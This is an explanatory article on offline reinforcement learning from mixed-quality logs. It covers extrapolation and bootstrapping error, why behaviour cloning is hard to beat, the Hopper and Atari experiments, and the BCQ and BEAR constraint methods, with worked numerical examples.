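# Offline reinforcement learning from mixed-quality logged data: why it fails and what the D4RL benchmarks show

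## The problem of learning from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has the same goal but cannot act while it learns. It has to work out a good way of behaving using only a fixed log of decisions that people or other programs made earlier and what followed each one.

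Many logs are of mixed quality. A hospital's treatment records come from many physicians, and a robot's records include its clumsy early attempts as well as its later successes. Because the log also contains the rewards, a learning method should in principle be able to pick out the competent behaviour and ignore the rest. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes mixed results in published comparisons. Offline reinforcement learning did much better than copying the log on some tasks, but several other studies reported that copying did better, on poor data as well as on expert data.

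### States, actions and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, which contains everything relevant to what happens next (for a walking robot, roughly the angles and speeds of its joints). The program takes an action a. The environment then produces a reward r, a single number, and moves to a next state s', possibly with some randomness. One attempt from start to finish is a trajectory. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The probability that it takes action a in state s is π(a|s). For a policy with no randomness, π(s) is the action it takes in state s.

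Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the return of a trajectory is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight in that return.

Most of the relevant methods estimate a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy π. The Q-function satisfies a recursive rule called the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action.

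Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γQ(s', π(s')) ]

An algorithm can therefore learn by taking a recorded transition (s, a, r, s'), computing the target r + γQ(s', π(s')), and moving its estimate of Q(s, a) towards that target. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the estimate for the next step is 5, the target is 5.5, so a current estimate of 4 should go up. Training one estimate towards a target that contains another, here the 5, is known as bootstrapping, and it causes most of the trouble in this field. The log supplies the state, action, reward and next state, but the next action, π(s'), comes from the policy being trained, and the log may contain no example of that action in s'.

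Q-learning uses the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its target becomes r + γ max Q(s', a'), where the maximum is over all actions a'. The deep Q-network, or DQN, represents Q with a neural network and reduces the squared gap between estimate and target, usually computing the target from an older, frozen copy of the network for stability. Searching for the maximum works for a handful of actions but not when an action is a list of continuous motor torques, so actor-critic methods add a second network. The critic estimates Q from Bellman targets as before. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it to increase Q(s, π(s)) in the recorded states. Training alternates between the two networks.

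Both families are off-policy, meaning that the target does not depend on how the recorded experience was collected, so in principle they can run on a fixed log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, notes that this only requires filling the memory with the log and setting the number of newly collected steps to zero. But Google's *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that these methods generally succeed only when they can also interact with the environment.

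The terminology is somewhat inconsistent. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that "off-policy" methods often keep collecting data during training, and that "batch" reinforcement learning can mean learning from either a fixed log or one that grows in rounds. "Offline" is now the usual term for learning with no new data.

### Why anyone would use a log

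Learning from a fixed log is often the only practical option. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as fields where fresh data are expensive, risky or slow to obtain. Medicine is the starkest example that Levine and colleagues discuss. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients, and letting a half-trained one experiment on them would be unacceptable, but hospitals already hold treatment histories that record physicians' choices. Dialogue systems are expensive to train through live trials because each trial needs a person, but companies can record the conversations their staff already have.

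For robots, the argument is more about reusing logged data, because a robot can practise some skills but not every skill in every kitchen. Levine and colleagues cite a grasping system that learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the real robots improved it considerably.

Logs can come from earlier reinforcement learning runs, human demonstrations or hand-written controllers. The benchmark paper *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) also describes passively recorded logs, such as those of users clicking through a website or cars driving with cameras on. The people in those records may not have been attempting the task that the new policy has to perform. Whatever produced the log is called the behaviour policy, even if it was many policies or many people.

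Learning from a fixed log is older than deep learning. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) repeatedly refits regression trees to the Q-learning target on a fixed set of transitions, without assuming anything about how they were generated. *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) traces such methods to least-squares techniques of the 1990s and lists applications in robotics, power systems, water reservoirs and medicine.

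### Copying the log

Behaviour cloning is an alternative that does not estimate values. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the logged action from the state, and it ignores the rewards.

For example, suppose a mixed log includes a state with three possible actions, and the attempt ends after the choice.

| Action | Share of the log | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left | 80% | 2 |
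| right | 20% | 10 |
| up | 0% | 0 |

A perfect clone goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, so its expected return is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, the same as the log's average. The best logged action, going right, earns 10. A deterministic clone that always takes the most common action goes left every time and earns only 2.

More data will not help. A log a thousand times larger with the same proportions gives a more accurate copy of the same mediocre behaviour. Kumar and colleagues put this into a formula. They model cloning as copying frequencies, so that the clone takes action a in state s with probability n(s, a)/n(s), the number of times the log pairs that action with that state divided by the number of times the state occurs. They measure coverage with a coefficient C∗: compare how often the best policy visits each state-action pair with how often the log contains it, and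 take the largest ratio. A log from the best policy itself has C∗ = 1. In the example the best policy always goes right and the log does so a fifth of the time, so C∗ = 1/0.2 = 5. With returns scaled to at most 1, their upper bound on the clone's shortfall is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

(C∗ − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

where H is the effective length of the task, |S| the number of states and N the number of logged transitions. The second term shrinks as the log grows. The first contains no N at all.

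Still, 3.6 is a respectable baseline. The clone never goes up, because the log contains no upward moves, and cloning involves no bootstrapping that could go wrong. A method that uses the rewards badly can easily do worse.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions. To beat the behaviour policy, the learned policy has to act differently from it, so the networks must produce sensible outputs for situations unlike their training data. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and it can make the learned policy do worse than the behaviour policy. It arises through the actions during training and through the states at deployment.

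Suppose that, during training, Q-learning updates its estimate for an earlier state using a logged transition into the state with the three actions. To compute the target, it needs the highest of the three action values. The log gives good evidence that left is worth 2 and right is worth 10, but no evidence about up. A neural network outputs a value for any input, so it still assigns one to up, say 12. The maximum is now 12, so the learned policy goes up and earns 0. The error also enters the target for the earlier state, making that state look better than it is. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this kind of mistake extrapolation error.

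The estimated values of unlogged actions can be too high or too low, but taking a maximum selects the ones that are too high. Training an actor to raise Q has the same effect more gradually. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overestimate can even be mildly useful, and the program corrects it by trying the action and seeing that the reward is lower than predicted. With a fixed log, the program can't try the action, so the error is never corrected.

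Unfamiliar states are a separate, older problem. A log of competent driving contains very few moments at the edge of the road. A policy trained on it will eventually make a small mistake and drift towards the edge, where it has little training data and is more likely to make another mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of this problem. A policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it chooses the actions itself. In a task of 100 steps with one error per 1,000 decisions, that allows up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with an expected 0.1 if the states had stayed like the expert's.

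The T² figure has influenced how people think about cloning, perhaps too much. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy more heavily the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They proved that, for a deterministic expert and a single policy shared across all time steps, the shortfall grows only linearly with the length of the task, and not at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised gap to the expert stayed flat or shrank slightly as tasks got longer. They also found that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts with some randomness and reward accrues at every step. This exception matters for mixed-quality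 data because a mixture of good and bad policies will usually look random in the log.

The distinction between unfamiliar states and unlogged actions helps explain why cloning is so hard to beat. Levine and colleagues observe that unfamiliar states do no damage during training, since the standard algorithms evaluate the Q-function and the policy only at states in the log. Unlogged actions do cause damage during training, when their estimated values enter the Bellman target. Value-based methods therefore face both problems, while cloning, which has no Bellman target, faces only the problem of unfamiliar states.

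### What counts as success

In the example, a successful method goes right and earns 10. A method that earned 5 would improve on the clone's 3.6 but would still get only half of the return available from actions in the log. It would be unreasonable to expect a method to evaluate up, because the log would be the same whether up's true return were 0, as it is, or 100. The sensible target is the best behaviour within the support of the log, meaning the actions that the behaviour policy took with non-negligible probability.

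This target is attainable in theory. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a cautious value-based method that marks down the value of rarely logged actions. The leading term of its bound is √(C∗|S|H/N), again omitting logarithmic factors. Unlike the cloning bound, this goes to zero as the log grows, even when most of the log is poor. A poorer log requires more data, and with C∗ = 5 it takes five times as many transitions to shrink the leading term to the same level as with C∗ = 1. If the log had contained no instance of the action right, no amount of data would have helped. Levine and colleagues set that case aside because no algorithm can fix it, and assume that the log covers the rewarding parts of the task.

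In longer tasks, a policy can do better than the best logged attempt by combining parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a log in which one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C. No trajectory runs from A to C, but the log contains both legs of the trip, and the Bellman target combines them almost automatically. Suppose each leg is a single step and the only reward is 10, for reaching C. From the second trajectory, the Q-function learns that moving from B to C is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the target for the step from A to B is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though the trajectory containing that step received no reward. Levine and colleagues give a larger hypothetical example, in which a cooking robot might learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from records of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots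 and cucumbers.

Bootstrapping is the source of both the main attraction and the main hazard, because it carries errors from one trajectory to another as readily as it carries value. Fonteneau and colleagues noted in 2012 that a policy derived from a fitted value function may fail to reproduce an optimal trajectory, even when the problem is deterministic and the log contains that complete trajectory from the starting state. Simply imitating the trajectory would succeed.

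## 2018–2019: how extrapolation error was found

### What "off-policy" seemed to promise

Little in the theory of Q-learning suggested that a fixed log would be a problem. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state-action pair, provably converges to the optimal values if every possible transition keeps appearing in the data and the updates never stop.

DQN and related actor-critic methods inherited the label "off-policy" from this older algorithm. In a preprint of December 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues pointed out that in practice these algorithms learned from data that was much easier to use than data from an unrelated policy. They stored their own recent experience in a replay buffer and explored by making small random changes to their preferred actions, so the buffer stayed close to what the current policy would do. There had been earlier signs of a problem, such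 as findings that a very large replay buffer could make an agent perform worse.

### Three logs from a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the belief with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm. They trained a DDPG agent, without letting it interact with the environment, on three logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. Another DDPG agent, called the behaviour agent, had produced each log. Since both agents used the same algorithm, a difference in their performance would suggest that the way the data were collected was responsible.

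| Log | How the behaviour agent produced it | Exploration noise added to actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final buffer | Everything it experienced in 1 million steps of training | Gaussian, N(0, 0.5) |
| Concurrent | 1 million steps of training, with the offline agent learning from the same buffer as it filled | Gaussian, N(0, 0.1) |
| Imitation | 1 million transitions collected after its training had finished | None specified |

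The final buffer is the closest of the three to a mixed-quality log because it holds early failures as well as later successes. The experimenters used heavy noise to make its actions more varied. For the imitation log, they trained 15 agents and used the best five as experts. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and, every 5,000 steps, measured the learner's average reward over ten noise-free attempts.

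The offline agent did much worse than the behaviour agent on all three logs, even on the final buffer, which had a wide spread of actions. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions and there was still a large gap between them in every trial. On the imitation log, the offline agent soon began taking actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task. Behaviour cloning did best on that log.

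The experimenters also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy earned. The offline agent's estimates were unstable or diverged on all three logs, while the behaviour agent's estimates in the concurrent experiment stayed very stable. Supplementary runs on other simulated robots showed similar failures. However, the experiments tested only one algorithm, a limitation that later proved important.

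### Three causes

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes. The simplest is missing data. If the log has nothing close to a state-action pair, the network's estimate for that pair can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias arises when outcomes are partly random. Suppose an action leads to a return of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the log contains it once, with the good outcome. Learning from that log gives the action a value of 10, but its true value is 5. This cause probably explains little of the Hopper result, since the same state and action always produce the same next state in the simulator. In a deterministic environment, one example of a transition is enough, and the paper proves that tabular Q-learning can then evaluate a policy exactly if the policy never leaves the logged state-action pairs.

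Training mismatch affects even actions that the log contains. Training reduces the average error over logged transitions, so an action that accounts for one transition in a thousand has about a thousandth of the influence on the result. If the learned policy often chooses that action, it relies on an estimate that training hardly shaped. Giving such transitions more weight helps only if the log contains some.

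The paper's appendix gives an example of a learner failing on a problem with only two states. In state 0, action B earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action A earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The log contains only these two transitions, and the best policy alternates between them. The learner is an older, kernel-based method that estimates an action's value from logged examples of the same action in nearby states. With only one example of each action, it gives B the same value in both states.

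With γ = 0.9, the learner correctly calculates that B is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 in state 0 and that A is worth 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74 in state 1. But it also assigns 5.26 to B in state 1, where nobody ever tried it. So it picks B in both states, collects the reward once and gets stuck. The log contained no mistakes, but the learner failed because it compared A's correct value in state 1 with an estimate for B that no data supported.

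### How a wrong guess spreads

In the earlier three-action example, the network estimated a value of 12 for the unlogged action "up", while the best logged action was worth 10. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the target for moving into that state from the one before it should be 0.9 × 10 = 9, but it is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. One step further back, the target is 9.72 instead of 8.1. Even thousands of logged transitions from these earlier states would not correct the error, because training moves the estimate towards the inflated target on every one of them.

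A single error like this shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back. Taking a maximum is a larger problem because it creates a new error at every state, even when the network's estimates are right on average. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the network's error on each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten is on average about 1.54 too high, because the maximum selects the action with the most positive error.

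Let b be the amount by which the maximum inflates the next state's value at each backup (each update towards a Bellman target), and let e be the inflation that builds up in the estimates. The target inherits both, discounted once, so e = γ(b + e). Solving for e gives

e = γb/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, that is 99 times b. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Errors with a standard deviation of 1 are 1% of that value, but with ten actions b is about 1.54, so they inflate the estimate by about 99 × 1.54 ≈ 152, to roughly 252.

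This is large but finite, whereas some of the estimates in the experiments grew without settling. That can happen if the network always values the best-looking unlogged action a fraction k above the logged one, instead of a fixed amount above it. Each backup then multiplies the estimate by γ(1 + k) before adding the reward. Once γ(1 + k) reaches 1, positive rewards make the estimate grow without limit, and with γ = 0.99 this takes a k of only about 1%. Real networks are less regular, but they generalise between similar actions, so raising the value of a logged action tends to raise the values of similar unlogged actions too.

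An online agent corrects such errors by trying the actions it overestimates, and this probably explains much of the concurrent result. The behaviour agent could correct its own errors this way. The offline agent started from different random weights, so it overestimated different actions. The shared buffer contained evidence against those estimates only where the behaviour agent happened to try the same actions.

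### Why more expert data did not help

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, gave the name bootstrapping error to the error that enters through the target when it uses out-of-distribution actions. They described its accumulation with a recursion. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error after k rounds of Q-learning, meaning the gap between the current estimate and the optimal value. Let δₖ(s, a) be the new error from round k, the gap between the current estimate and the target it was supposed to match. Then

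ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s', a')]

where the maximum is over next actions a' and the expectation is over next states s'. The total error is at most the new error plus the discounted worst error at the next step. If the new error never exceeded 1 anywhere, the total could still reach 100 with γ = 0.99.

Training reduces the new error δ only at logged state-action pairs, but the maximum in the recursion ranges over every action, so the total error can be very large even when the training loss is low. The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which the behaviour policy usually moves toward the wrong corner. Under ordinary Q-learning, large errors spread from rarely visited squares into squares that the log covers well.

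Their main diagnostic experiment trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm than DDPG, on expert transitions from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The resulting policies earned negative returns while the critic predicted large positive ones. Kumar's (2019) blog post about the work, *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, compares logs of 10,000 and 100,000 expert transitions. With the larger log, performance deteriorated as training went on. No run succeeded at any log size, although the deterioration resembles overfitting, which more data normally fixes.

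This result concerns adding more expert data, and doesn't show that offline learning fails to benefit from data in general. Ten times as many expert transitions contain ten times as many good strides but hardly any falls, so the learner still has no evidence that bad actions are bad.

A further experiment by Kumar and colleagues supports this reading. They collected a million transitions each from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies on several simulated robots, then trained TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, on each dataset. TD3 often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. A random policy takes all actions with equal probability, so no action is out of distribution. Fujimoto and colleagues had similarly found that DDPG could learn to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-jointed arm from just 5,000 random transitions, because random actions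 cover such small tasks well.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from copying, where expert data are best and random data are useless. It is fairly encouraging for mixed-quality logs, because a value-based method can learn which actions to avoid from the poor behaviour that makes a clone worse. The Hopper final buffer is an exception, since it contained plenty of poor behaviour and DDPG still failed on it.

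### The Atari counter-evidence

In July 2019, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi reported a much more encouraging result in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They saved everything a DQN agent experienced while learning each of 60 Atari games, then trained recent off-policy algorithms on those logs alone. The offline agents outperformed the fully trained DQN agent.

The successful algorithms included QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of the average, and the paper's random ensemble mixture, which trains randomly weighted combinations of several Q estimates. Neither algorithm prevents the policy from choosing unlogged actions. QR-DQN beat plain DQN offline, and the Adam optimiser worked better than the older RMSProp.

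The most likely reason standard algorithms worked on the Atari logs, despite breaking down on other fixed data, is the logs' coverage. According to the release page for the logs, *DQN Replay Dataset*, each training run lasted 200 million frames. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, so a run contains about 50 million transitions, 50 times as many as the Hopper logs. An Atari game also has at most 18 actions, whereas Hopper's actions are lists of continuous motor torques, so no log could include every possible action. The Atari logs also run from the agent's first random moves to its best play, so they contain many mistakes and their consequences.

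Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by reducing their logs, and performance dropped when they kept only 1% of the data. This is better evidence than a comparison between papers because the games and algorithms stayed the same.

They also reran the final-buffer experiment, and this time an offline agent trained with TD3 instead of DDPG beat the behaviour agent. TD3 trains two critics and builds its target from the lower of their estimates, which counteracts the overestimation that comes from maximizing. So at least part of the original final-buffer failure seems to have been due to a weakness of DDPG, which makes the exception noted above less of a problem than it looked. But standard algorithms can still fail on narrow logs, as TD3 did on near-optimal data in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

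Xi, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning*, tried to make the coverage explanation precise. They noticed that supporters of random ensemble mixture and of BCQ, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the logged actions, each reported beating the other. The two camps had used different kinds of log. One kind came from a partly trained agent, and the other from an agent's entire training history. Xi and colleagues derived an upper bound on extrapolation error in which each state contributes a term proportional to

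Σ π(a|s) / √(N · β(a|s))

where the sum is over actions, N is the number of times the state occurs in the log, and β(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a there. The quantity under the root is simply the expected number of times the log contains that action in that state. Suppose there are two actions and the learned policy chooses each half the time. If the log is also split evenly, the sum is 1.41/√N. If the log is split 90 to 10, it rises to 2.11/√N, about 50% more.

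The proof that an even spread of actions minimizes this term assumes that the learned policy also chooses uniformly among actions. That nearly assumes the conclusion, and no good policy behaves that way. The bound is useful for describing how error depends on counts, but it does not establish that random data are best for learning a good policy.

### Learning by watching

The experiments of 2018 and 2019 did not show how much of the failure came from bootstrapping, the data, or the neural network. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the concurrent experiment to separate these factors. An active agent plays a game and learns from it. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order, and acts only during evaluation.

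In experiments with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation, the passive agent generally failed to learn properly across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the active agent's preferred action and less similar for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

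To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the passive agent's targets with those of the active agent. Both networks then trained on the same sequence of targets, which was good enough for the active agent to learn from. The passive agent's overestimation disappeared, but its performance barely improved except in the easiest games, such as Pong.

In a second set of experiments, they trained an agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The copy, which already played well, then continued to train on games played by the frozen original. Its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed, somewhat more slowly, when the copy trained instead on the original's last replay buffer, which held data from many successive versions of the policy.

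The collapse happened even without bootstrapping or a maximum in the training target. In one version of the Atari experiment, the copy used supervised learning to predict the returns that the frozen agent had obtained. Its predictions became accurate for the frozen agent's usual behaviour, but for rarely taken actions they were often wrong and sometimes too high. A policy that picks the action with the highest prediction will choose those overestimated actions, as in the two-state example.

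These results qualify the emphasis that Kumar and colleagues placed on bootstrapping. Bootstrapping seems to explain why estimated values grow very large, but a policy can fail without such growth if the network misestimates the values of poorly covered actions and the policy selects actions based on those estimates.

The same study's evidence on coverage is supportive but not fully consistent. The passive agent came closer to matching the active agent when the active agent took more random actions, although the extra randomness also made the active agent worse at some games. Training longer on the same data made the passive agent worse, and a larger replay buffer helped a little but mostly delayed the decline. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that Agarwal and colleagues got better results because of the size of their logs, but the buffer experiments only partly support this. The Atari replay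 logs also came from a version of the games that repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of using its new choice. Ostrovski and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation, because adding the same kind of randomness made no substantial difference to the passive agent.

The gap between the active and passive agents also depends on the network. On small control tasks, wider networks narrowed the gap and deeper ones widened it. On Atari, when the passive agent shared all of the active agent's layers except the last and trained only that one, it performed as well as the active agent. This suggests that a deep network's flexibility is part of the problem, since a passive agent that can adjust only its final layer has much less room to generalise differently from the active agent.

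Of the remedies tested, letting the passive agent act worked best. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared with an even mixture. Offline learning rules this out by definition, so the first algorithms designed for the problem, BCQ and BEAR, restricted which actions the policy could choose.

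## 2018–2021: keeping the policy close to the logged actions

If value estimates go wrong for actions that the log does not contain, the simplest remedy is to stop the learner from choosing those actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed this in the paper that named extrapolation error. Their algorithm, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), has a basic version for problems small enough to store every value in a table. It is ordinary Q-learning with a narrower maximum in the target,

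r + γ max Q(s', a')

where a' now ranges only over the actions that the log contains in state s'. In the three-action example, the maximum covers left and right, so the false estimate of 12 for up no longer matters and the earlier state gets a target based on the correct value of 10. The rule also fixes the two-state example. Action A is the only logged action in state 1, so the learner takes it and keeps alternating as it should.

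For finite, deterministic problems, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this rule converges to the best policy that stays within the logged state-action pairs. From any state in the log, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof requires the usual conditions on learning rates and repeated sampling. It also requires a coherent log, meaning that every next state is the start of another logged transition unless the attempt ended there. A log of complete trajectories is always coherent.

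The guarantee doesn't carry over to problems with random outcomes, where one lucky result can still make a logged action look too good. Continuous states are a more basic problem because a robot, for example, almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles. Applied literally, the rule would allow only one action per state and leave the learner no choice, so the practical algorithm needs a looser definition of a logged action.

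### How BCQ chooses an action

BCQ implements this looser idea with a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on the log. The encoder turns a logged state and action into a short random code, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. After training, the decoder can take a new state and a random code and output an action that resembles those logged in similar states.

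To act in a given state, BCQ then does the following:

1. It draws ten candidate actions from the decoder.
2. A perturbation network adjusts each candidate by at most a small amount Φ, originally 0.05, in the direction that raises its estimated value.
3. BCQ takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.

With one candidate and no adjustment, this is just behaviour cloning. With unlimited candidates and adjustments, it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

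BCQ chooses the next action in the Bellman target in the same way, but with some added pessimism. It trains two Q-networks and scores each candidate as 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one. The more the networks disagree, the further the score falls below their average. For example, estimates of 4 and 12 average 8 but give a score of 6. Networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the weighting pushes the policy towards states that the log covers.

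In a separate test on expert Hopper data, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a policy to choose the actions on which an ensemble of four or ten Q-networks agreed most. This stabilized the value estimates but was not enough to keep the policy close to the expert's actions, and the policy did worse than BCQ.

On the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation logs, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy with one set of hyperparameters, although cloning remained best on the expert data. A fourth log, closer to the mixed-quality problem, held 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator, while DDPG, DQN and cloning did poorly. One of the clones used BCQ's generative model without the Q-networks, so BCQ's advantage probably came from choosing among candidate actions by their estimated value.

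This was a fairly easy test, since the expert's intended action, or one near it, was still the most common choice. BCQ has more trouble when good actions are rare. Ten random draws include an action 89% of the time if it makes up 20% of the log in a given state, but only about 10% of the time if it makes up 1%.

### Matching the log or staying within its support

Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ's constraint was too strict because it keeps the policy's whole action distribution close to the behaviour policy's. To avoid extrapolation error, they argued, the policy only has to stay within the behaviour policy's support. If the behaviour policy is nearly random, a policy that has to resemble it will also be nearly random, even if the log contains enough information to do well.

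The three-action example shows the difference. A common way to enforce closeness is to maximize the expected Q-value minus α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learned policy π and the behaviour policy β. The KL divergence is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

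so an action's share depends both on its estimated value and on how often the log contains it. In practice β comes from a fitted model, which will usually give even unlogged actions some small probability. Suppose the model gives left 80%, right 19.9% and up 0.1%, and the critic's estimates are 2, 10 and the mistaken 12.

| Penalty strength α | Left | Right | Up | True expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
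| 8 | 59.5% | 40.2% | 0.3% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 96.3% | 3.6% | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.1 |

The policy still goes left most of the time with the strong penalty, because most of the logged actions go left. With the weak penalty, it goes up almost every time and gets almost no reward. An intermediate penalty works well here, but finding it requires knowing the true returns.

A support constraint excludes actions that are too rare in the log. Kumar and colleagues define the permitted set Π_ε as all policies that give zero probability to any action with β(a|s) < ε. With ε = 5%, the policy may choose left and right in any proportion but may never choose up. The best permitted policy always goes right and earns 10. Raising ε to 25% would exclude right as well.

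### BEAR's performance bound

The algorithm that Kumar and colleagues built on this idea is BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). They supported it with a bound on how far the learned policy's value can fall short of the optimum when the Bellman target may use only policies from some set Π. Up to a constant factor, the expected shortfall is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ + 1/(1 − γ) · S(Π)

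Here δ is the error left after each round of fitting the Q-function to its targets, averaged over the log's states for the worst policy in Π. The concentrability coefficient C(Π) measures how far policies in Π can move from the states in the log. The suboptimality constant S(Π) is the most a single backup can lose because the best action is not available.

Widening Π raises C and lowers S. If Π contains only the policy that produced the log, C has its minimum value, 1, but in the example the backup uses the log's average of 3.6 instead of 10. If Π contains every policy, S is zero but C can be infinite. The support set Π_ε is a compromise. Kumar and colleagues proved that its C is finite, although the upper bound they proved grows as the rarest reachable state appears less often in the log.

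The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is much too loose to predict performance. With γ = 0.99, the first multiplier is 9,900, so an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 99 even when C is 1.

The argument for support also assumes that δ is small for every supported action, including rare ones. Kumar and colleagues expected flexible neural networks to satisfy this, but the fit may be poor for rare actions because of training mismatch. They tried giving these actions more weight in the Bellman loss, which the theory supports, and this didn't help much.

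### A rough stand-in for support

BEAR cannot search over Π_ε directly, because it doesn't know β and actions are continuous. It instead limits the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between a few actions x from the policy and a few actions y from a model of the log:

MMD² = average k(x, x') − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y')

The kernel k is a similarity score that is high for nearby actions and low for distant ones. If the policy's actions are far from the log's, the middle term is small and the MMD is large. BEAR raises the Q-value while trying to keep the MMD, averaged over the states in the log, below 0.05. To do this, it increases a penalty weight when the average is above that threshold and reduces it when the average is below.

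With enough samples, however, MMD detects any difference between two distributions, including differences in how often the same actions occur, so it is not a measure of support. The case for using it depends on having few samples. In simulations with one-dimensional normal distributions, Kumar and colleagues found that with ten samples or fewer, a uniform distribution over roughly the same range could have a slightly lower MMD from the normal distribution than a second set of draws from that same distribution. A small sample shows the range of the actions but little about their frequencies. BEAR also worked slightly better with four or five samples than with ten, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

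BEAR can introduce another error because it fits a single bell curve to the logged actions in each state. If left is a steering value of −0.5 and right is +0.5, a bell curve fitted to the 80/20 mixture would be centred near −0.3 and would treat values between left and right as typical, even though nobody steered that way.

In the original experiments, BEAR did much better than BCQ and plain TD3 on logs from partly trained policies, where BCQ often did about as well as behavior cloning. BEAR also worked on random and near-optimal data. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint made it worse on Hopper and Walker2d (a simulated two-legged walker), even after tuning, but worked well on HalfCheetah. BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long runs. Kumar and colleagues also warned that constraints on actions could be too conservative for logs from mixtures of policies.

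BEAR had a more serious weakness when trained on narrow human data. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a simulated robot hand that hammers nails, opens doors and moves objects. In five of the six experiments they highlighted, BEAR's performance peaked early and then fell as its Q-values grew far beyond the actual returns. The MMD constraint was designed to prevent this overestimation but did not do so reliably.

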